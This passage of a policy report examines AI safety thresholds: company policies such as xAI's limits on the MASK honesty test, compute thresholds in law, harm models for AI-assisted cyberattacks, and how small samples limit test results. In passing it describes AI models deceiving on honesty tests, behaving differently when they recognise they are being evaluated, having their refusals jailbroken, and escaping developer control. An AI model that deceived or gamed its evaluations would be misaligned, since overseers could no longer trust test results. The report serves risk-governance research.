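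The value for MASK is even harder to defend. A model that lies in 49% of the test cases passes. xAI included the test because it thinks a tendency to deceive may raise the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, but it also calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". A limit of one half cannot be calculated from scenarios that are so hard to specify. xAI also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, in which case a low dishonesty rate would be misleading.

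Anyone with access to a model can run MASK to check that number, but the restricted questions were in an internal test, so the public had to rely on xAI's own figure, if xAI gave one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company did not report whether the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 met the 1-in-20 limit. The same post quotes xAI's explanation that this model's MASK results were not a serious concern because people would use it mainly for programming. The rule made no exception for programming models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes some outside testing of a later model, including attempts to get past its refusals, but the testers received an early version, and xAI itself measured the response rate to harmful questions.

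xAI's June 2026 framework dropped both the 1-in-20 figure and the MASK limit. xAI now refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and its description of how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold closely resembles OpenAI's.

### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the same twelve companies' policies before Anthropic and xAI rewrote theirs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The graders published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

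Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any of the twelve got on each criterion would get 54%.

The weakest areas included *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this part, and many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In the graders' ideal, a company uses its risk tolerance to derive pairs of thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a virology test, its safeguards must block a certain share of attacks, and the company pauses if they can't. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a stated tolerance, a company may be unable to show that its other thresholds are set at the right level.

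These grades are also single numbers with a construct validity problem. They measure whether written commitments exist, so a company could score well while ignoring its policy, or score badly while behaving carefully. Scoring also involves judgement, as the graders acknowledge, and the criteria follow a framework that one of them helped to write. The overall percentages are therefore less informative than the consistent gap on risk tolerance, which readers can check against the quotations.

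### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have been more willing to set numbers. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set that threshold in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, use the same figure.

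| Instrument | Compute threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notifying the European Commission; testing the model; assessing and reducing its risks; reporting serious incidents; securing the model against theft |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government |
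| SB 53 | 10²⁶, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publishing information about new models and reporting serious incidents; large developers also have to publish and follow a safety framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶, with the same revenue limit for the main duties | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

These thresholds determine which developers have to do extra work, and none of them forbids releasing a model. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence suggests that it does. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but it must base that decision on the model's risks and not on the operation count alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend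 a similar role for compute, as a first filter.

Using compute as a filter makes the exact value less important, since if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to do extra paperwork. Legislators set these values by looking at the largest models of the time rather than by estimating harm. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold applied only to future models.

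### Easy to count, but the meaning changes

Compute suits a legal rule because people can check it in more than one way. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text):

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The hardware gives the same estimate if the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40% of full speed for 65 days. An auditor could calculate this from the cloud-computing bill without seeing the model. The estimate would have to be off by a factor of almost three to misclassify the model under the American threshold.

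An operation count can be accurate, but the capability it corresponds to changes as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, it will also fall below the EU threshold. Anthropic chose the factor of three as an illustration, but any steady improvement would have the same effect, faster or slower depending on the rate.

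Developers can also copy capabilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's outputs. According to xAI, distillation can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less compute than the original system used, which is a reason to guard its models' reasoning. A model can also perform better by spending more compute on each answer after training, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold for such changes, but lowering it would cover many more ordinary models, and keeping it where it is may miss some capable small ones.

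### Nvidia's A800 chip

Export controls show how quickly a company can design a product around a number. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

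Within about a month, Nvidia had announced a version for China called the A800. It had the same processing score but a transfer rate of 400, so the restriction did not apply. This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. The slower connection made the chip less useful, since training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but each A800 could calculate as fast as the chip the government had wanted to keep out of China. In October 2023, after Nvidia had had about a year to sell the A800, the government removed the transfer-rate condition, which brought the chip under the controls too.

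The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two separate limits, so Nvidia just had to get below one of them. Two measures compensate for each other's weaknesses only if exceeding *either* limit is enough to trigger the action. A law that regulated models only if they exceeded both a compute threshold and a capability threshold would have the same flaw.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

SB 53 also defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

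The law's definition is only partly a numerical risk threshold, because it gives a figure for how bad the harm must be but none for how likely. A one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths clearly falls within the definition, but whether a one-in-a-million chance does depends on how a court interprets "material". The British nuclear limits described earlier state a probability per year, so an operator can at least compare an estimate with them.

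That level of harm determines which dangers a large developer has to cover in its published framework, but reaching it does not prohibit anything. The developer chooses its own thresholds for recognising those dangers. OpenAI has adopted similar figures, including 50 deaths or $1 billion, in its definition of systemic risk. Anthropic deals with the legal definition in a separate document and reserves "catastrophic" in its main policy for far larger harms, such as threats to human existence.

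Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow a published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework. A company that promises an answer rate below 5% and releases a model at 7% has clearly broken its promise, but a breach is harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid precise numbers. xAI removed its two figures six months after the law took effect, though that may be a coincidence.

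New York came closer to banning releases. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of *critical harm*. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but set no numerical limit for unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under the amended law, which is due to take effect in January 2027, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

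### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several company thresholds concern *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds relative to a baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new kinds of weapons, with the best models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so any harm AI has added since then counts towards the threshold.

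A baseline can also rise with every release if a company compares its new model with those its competitors have already released. One serious argument for this comparison is that holding back a model may protect nobody when people can already get dangerous help from five others. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

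But a moving baseline can let total risk keep growing. Suppose AI models now create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and every developer releases a model only if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release can take the risk to 1.1%, the second to 1.21% and the tenth to about 2.6%, while each developer can honestly describe its own contribution as small. With a fixed baseline of 1%, the same rule would block the second of these releases.

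OpenAI has reserved the right to move in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that its framework says "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition could stop the climb in the example, but only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed starting point. If it measures each increase from the previous level, every small step can pass.

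Anthropic's policy makes reasoning about marginal risk more visible. If the company thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk in absolute terms, but goes ahead partly because of marginal risk, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. When the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, both have to approve the risk report. These requirements would reveal a rise in total risk without limiting it. A limit would have to bind every developer at once. Anthropic has set out the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt as risks grow, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

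## What risk models show about deriving a threshold from expected harm

A limit that binds every AI developer needs a unit that all of them can use. "Meaningful assistance" and "sufficient uplift" are hard to compare, but a company can in principle translate both into expected harm per year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempt this translation for cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want a *floor*, a minimum threshold that every company would share and measure in the same way, though any company could set a stricter one. Their harm model attempts the step that Koessler and colleagues recommend taking between deciding how much risk is acceptable and choosing a capability threshold.

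### From attacks to dollars

The cyber model divides cybercrime into ten *pathways*, ranging from mass phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each pathway,

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The modeller works this out for a world with the AI model and a world without it, subtracts one from the other and adds up the pathways:

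added harm = sum of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The final multiplier depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access and much less than 1 if only vetted customers have access. It is 2 if anyone can download the model, because people can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

In one pathway, criminals take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 5,000 more attempts a year, an increase of 10%. They assume that 60% of these would succeed, because the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or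 $12 billion a year.

This figure counts only the extra attempts and leaves out the criminals who were already attacking, although the general formula includes the model's effect on them. If they used the model too, and their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, they would succeed another 5,000 times and cause another $20 billion of harm.

The 60% success rate is also doubtful. Anterola and colleagues estimate it a second way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, such as 60% for breaking in and 65% for moving through the network. The result is 8.4%, which would reduce the pathway's added harm from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The 8.4% is also far below the 50% they give attackers without AI. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap between their two estimates and leave it as an open question.

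### Which results survive a change of inputs

In the risk model, public access to an AI model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten pathways. This total is scaled from a baseline of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime harm without AI. The baseline comes from a 2026 study that combined victim surveys with figures on security spending, and its 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

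Anterola and colleagues set most of the other inputs themselves, including how many attacks AI adds and how well each kind of release keeps criminals out. They also chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, but that share results from their choices and is not an empirical finding.

Anterola and colleagues compare the model's total with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, taken from the definitions of catastrophe in California and New York law. They treat the benchmark as just a rough reference, because the laws refer to a single incident, whereas the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The benchmark is only 0.2% of the baseline, so even a slight worsening of world cybercrime will exceed it.

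The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year for three values of the baseline.

| Release | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Use inside the company only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

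The added harm from public access exceeds the benchmark in every column. Even if defenders used AI well enough to cancel out all the added low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain at the middle baseline, which is still above the benchmark. However, these checks change one input at a time. Combining the lowest baseline, perfect defence against low-skill crime and the 8.4% success rate reduces the added harm to about $0.55 billion, which is below the benchmark. That combination is unlikely, but it uses only values that appear in the paper.

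The result for vetted customers is much more fragile. At the middle baseline, it would cross the benchmark if the multipliers, which nobody has measured, were about three times too low. Anterola and colleagues therefore make strong claims only about public access.

The risk model can also be used in reverse to calculate how strong the safeguards must be. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 1.5%, so safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective exposure to the AI model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. The target ranges from about 7% with the lowest baseline to about 0.7% with the highest. SaferAI's graders looked for company policies that pair a level of capability with a required strength of safeguards, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same pairing.

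The 1.5% is a target for auditors to check, and Anterola and colleagues don't suggest that any existing system meets it. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often jailbreaks work and how easily criminals can steal a customer's account. Much of this information may not be public.

### A floor that does not come from the harm estimate

Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold as the floor for cyberattacks. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the simulated network attack from start to finish at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero.

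The harm model gives little reason to put the threshold there. Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, adds an estimated $67.9 billion of harm, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10, adds $55.9 billion. An AI model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion, because the assumed help with phishing and other simple crimes stays the same. If the limit were $1 billion a year, the threshold would have to be at a much lower level of capability.

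Anterola and colleagues accept that the floor does not depend on the dollar figures. They justify the floor by noting that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success marks a visible change in what AI can do. This is a sensible reason to start examining a model more closely, but it does not establish how much harm the model would cause. They say that the floor should not decide releases by itself. A company would still have to assess the risk, test its safeguards and put the decision through its governance process.

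### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Expert estimates could replace many of the numbers that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for collecting them. Each expert makes estimates alone, discusses them with the group, and then revises them alone. For every quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those limits.

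The questions link risk to test results. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a crime group is to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware if the hardest task its AI model can solve is task X. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating test performance to risk.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and calculates the total harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible totals. A company could then say it is 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model passes a certain test. Anterola and colleagues put off this step, so their figures are point estimates.

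The same group at SaferAI tried the procedure on nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert could have to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

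Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when a model multiplies the quantities together. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each 70% lower, the product is 97% lower. In the study, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did in some cases.

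Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and both made odd estimates. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less added risk from a more capable model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them mainly so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is hard when risk is described with a word like "significant".

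The method may also underestimate rare disasters. Suppose 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that yes-or-no cut-offs ignore uncertainty in the assessment and are hard to adjust when new evidence appears. They recommend *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks.

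A small invented example shows how the updating works. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, a phishing campaign succeeds 10% of the time, and otherwise 4% of the time. The overall chance of success is 5.2% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4%). The model then passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models would pass, but only 30% of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to

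(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

and the campaign's chance of success rises to about 6.6%. A report of real attacks could change the estimate again, as could better spam filters.

The network can also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's view as a certain number of observations. If an expert's estimate of 10% counts as 20 cases, and investigators then record 9 successes in 30 real attacks, the new estimate is (2 + 9) ÷ (20 + 30), or 22%. If the expert's view had counted as 200 cases, the new estimate would be under 13%. When data are scarce, the result therefore depends heavily on how much weight the modeller gives the experts.

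Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with a case study of phishing but do not propose a particular threshold. A company that uses a network still has to decide whether to release the model, so somebody must choose how probable a given harm has to be before the company holds the model back. The cut-off is then a probability instead of a test score, which is closer to what people care about but takes more assumptions to calculate.

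### What aviation and nuclear regulators can rely on

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is far more precise than anything in these AI models, but nobody could check it by testing a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues note that a billion flight-hours is 114,155 years of continuous flying. Britain's nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year have the same problem. An inspector relying on the accident record alone would need about 30,000 plant-years without a death to be 95% confident that even the 1 in 10,000 limit was met.

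Engineers in both industries therefore rely on models too. In a *fault tree*, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in 10 billion per hour. The nuclear industry also asks experts to estimate what it cannot measure, as AI modellers do.

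These industries have an advantage because they can check the inputs to the calculation. Thousands of aircraft carry the same type of pump or valve for decades, so engineers can count how often it breaks. When they change a design, they usually keep most of its parts. These failures also don't involve an adversary trying to get around the safety system.

The AI systems that developers assess keep changing, and so do the threats. The SaferAI study linked many of its estimates to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In October 2025 the researchers assumed the best models could solve 55% of them. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected the same test because models were solving about 93%, too many for it to distinguish well between them. Criminals also change their methods, and Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may no longer describe what they do. Ziosi,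 Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this speed of change.

Aviation also has a natural unit of exposure, the flight-hour. If airlines fly twice as much, a limit per flight-hour allows twice as many accidents. A limit of $1 billion of harm per year does not rise with use, so a model could exceed it by becoming popular, even if each user became no more dangerous.

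The gap between the two British limits would be easier for AI regulators to copy. Because the limits differ by a factor of 100, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may still fall in the middle band, where it leads to more safety work rather than a wrong approval.

### Why biological weapons get no number

The harm formula is even harder to apply to biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues would measure harm in casualties instead of dollars, but they found too little evidence to support any figure. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that their observed rate is effectively zero. Experts can still estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed, but modellers have no record of attempts, successes or typical harm to check estimates against.

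Even the structure of the calculation is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues split an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. If an attacker must pass every stage, the probabilities multiply, so one hard stage keeps the overall chance of success low however much AI helps with the others. For example, if the other five stages together have a 1% chance of success, an AI model that raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 40% to 80% raises the overall chance only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

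However, an attacker may have several ways to pass a stage. With three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A model with only one route per stage would underestimate the danger. AI may also be making the hard stages easier, since researchers already use it to design proteins and guide laboratory work.

Anterola and colleagues give an example of a future floor, which might apply when a model doubles the probability of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios and the improvement comes from the stages that now stop most attackers. That rule needs expert estimates for each stage, which nobody has yet collected in a form that companies could share. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do well, and no single test covers the whole process, has been independently validated,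 and is hard enough to separate the best models.

### A speed limit for AI research

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate the harm from automating AI research, because nobody has seen it happen and it could make many risks worse. Their threshold is instead based on the speed of progress. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as a fixed historical trend for at least three months.

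They arrived at this rule by looking for something that the existing company policies already imply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for "several months". Anthropic refers to a doubling of speed, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean an average over one year. If "several months" means three, both rules allow the same amount of extra progress. Twice the normal speed for a year produces one extra year's worth, and so does five times the normal speed for a quarter of a year:

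(2 − 1) × 1 = (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1

The speed of progress is measured as the rise in Epoch Capabilities Index score between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index by combining many benchmarks into one score.

Anthropic published figures from its own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 after another 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 16.4. Anthropic's progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times. The scores are approximate because Anterola and colleagues read them off a graph.

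This number is much easier to calculate than expected harm, but it has its own weaknesses. It does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, though Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for stronger safety measures whatever its cause. The number also lags, since a new model can only speed up research after the company has built it. A company that uses a model internally for months before releasing it will appear to be progressing more slowly than it is, unless auditors know when the model was finished.

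The rule also misses acceleration that is slower but lasts longer. A company that progressed at four times the normal speed for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as the rule is supposed to allow, without crossing the threshold. Limiting extra progress to one year's worth would catch both short and long periods of acceleration. Mythos Preview would have stayed below that limit too, with about seven months of extra progress.

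## How precisely tests can place a model above or below a threshold

Repeating the test for a capability threshold on the same model often gives a different number. The difference matters most when the model is close to the threshold and the test consists of only a few runs, as does the test behind Anterola and colleagues' proposed floor for cyberattacks.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

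The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built that test and named it The Last Ones. A model has to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's post reports 3 of 10.

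A *95% confidence interval* shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the exact interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A model whose true rate was at the lower end would get two or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the upper end would get two or fewer just as rarely.

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
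|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The large gap between the results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview does not establish that one model is better, because each had only ten attempts. If the two were equally good, a gap of at least four successes would appear about 17% of the time, by a standard test for small samples. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could even more easily be due to chance. AISI has another reason to think the newer version is stronger, because it completed a second simulated attack that the first version had failed to complete.

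Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%. Ten failures are weak evidence for that, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 18. The number of steps completed is more informative. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22, so Opus 4.6 was probably some way from finishing.

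### How much a model may spend on each attempt

The result also depends on the *token budget*, the total text a model may read and write during an attempt. AISI allowed 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so a model that never succeeds on the smaller budget might succeed on the larger one.

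*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the token budget affected the scores of 12 models on seven tests. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million, though the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off. A tenfold increase in the budget added about 12 percentage points on a test of advanced mathematics, but an even larger increase added almost nothing on a medical test. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a small budget by adding a standard amount to every score.

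Scores also depend on whether a model can submit more than one answer and whether it gets feedback. On a test of expert knowledge, allowing multiple answers raised models' scores by 9 points when they weren't told whether an answer was right, and by 25 points when they were. Attackers often get this kind of feedback, because a failed break-in is usually obvious.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally gain more from large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget will therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones and may make progress towards a threshold look slower than it is.

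Anterola and colleagues would write the budget and the testing software into their threshold. This prevents a developer from passing by cutting attempts short and makes results comparable between companies. But real attackers don't have to keep to the budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score. A rule could then require testing up to the most that a plausible attacker would spend. Regulators would have to revise that figure as tokens became cheaper.

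### A rule that any single success satisfies

Under Anterola and colleagues' rule, stronger safeguards start when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. That happens whenever the model succeeds at least once. With 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%, and with 1 in 1,000 it is still slightly above zero. One lucky attempt is therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, although Anterola and colleagues chose this wording to prevent that.

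A rule triggered by any successful attempt is defensible because a model that can't complete the attack will never trigger it by chance. But the rule can miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. If the true success rate is 5%, the chance of no success in ten attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At that rate, criminals who launched the same attack 100 times could expect about five successes.

The chance of missing such a model falls to 21% with 30 attempts and to 5% with 59. More attempts therefore make the rule stricter, and a company that tests more is more likely to trigger it. Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts fixed in advance, which would prevent a company from stopping while its model still has a clean record. Having a regulator choose the number would be safer still, because a company could commit to a very small one. AISI has released a tool that continues a test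 while the result is uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise enough, which could reduce the cost of the extra runs.

The opposite rule would put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring evidence that the model's success rate is below some limit, rather than evidence that the model can succeed. Ten attempts with no successes would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 26%.

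### How many clean answers a 1-in-20 rule needs

xAI's former limit on restricted questions shows what that burden involves. Suppose a model's true answer rate is exactly 5%. The chance that it refuses n randomly chosen questions in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a tester needs enough refusals to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 58.4

The tester therefore needs 59 questions without a single answer. If the model does answer some, the test has to be longer.

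| Questions the model answered | Questions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 4 | 181 |
| 5 | 208 |

On a 200-question test, the model would be allowed to answer at most four questions. If xAI's rule applied only to the score, it would be allowed to answer nine. Nine out of 200 is 4.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

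Under the stricter reading, a model with a true rate of 2%, well within the limit, would still fail about 37% of the time by answering five or more of the 200 questions. A longer test reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 questions, a model could answer up to 38 and still pass with 95% confidence, and a model with a true rate of 2% would almost never fail.

For lower limits, the number of clean answers needed is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000. A computer can ask and grade that many short questions, but 3,000 attempts at a 20-hour network attack would be very expensive.

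These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a tester rephrases 20 questions ten times each, the model may treat all ten versions alike, in which case the 200 answers will contain little more information than 20. The calculated confidence also applies only to questions like those in the test. If real attackers ask in other ways, even a precise result from a long test may not show how the model would respond to them.

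### What 445 benchmarks measured

Few researchers who publish AI tests do basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 language model benchmarks, of which only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, and they answered a set of questions about each.

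Their other counts concern construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Researchers define "harmlessness" differently, for example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

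Two experts independently assessed 46 of the articles in the review, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review's exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The review also covers only academic benchmarks, and the internal tests that developers use for release decisions could be better or worse.

One way to check validity is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should agree more closely than scores on tests of different abilities. Written biology tests could pass this check and still measure danger poorly. If they all test knowledge and none tests whether a person can carry out an experiment, their scores will agree even though they all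 miss the same practical skill. Detecting that gap requires an experiment outside the tests.

### Novices in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score might suggest that the model would let an amateur do an expert's work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

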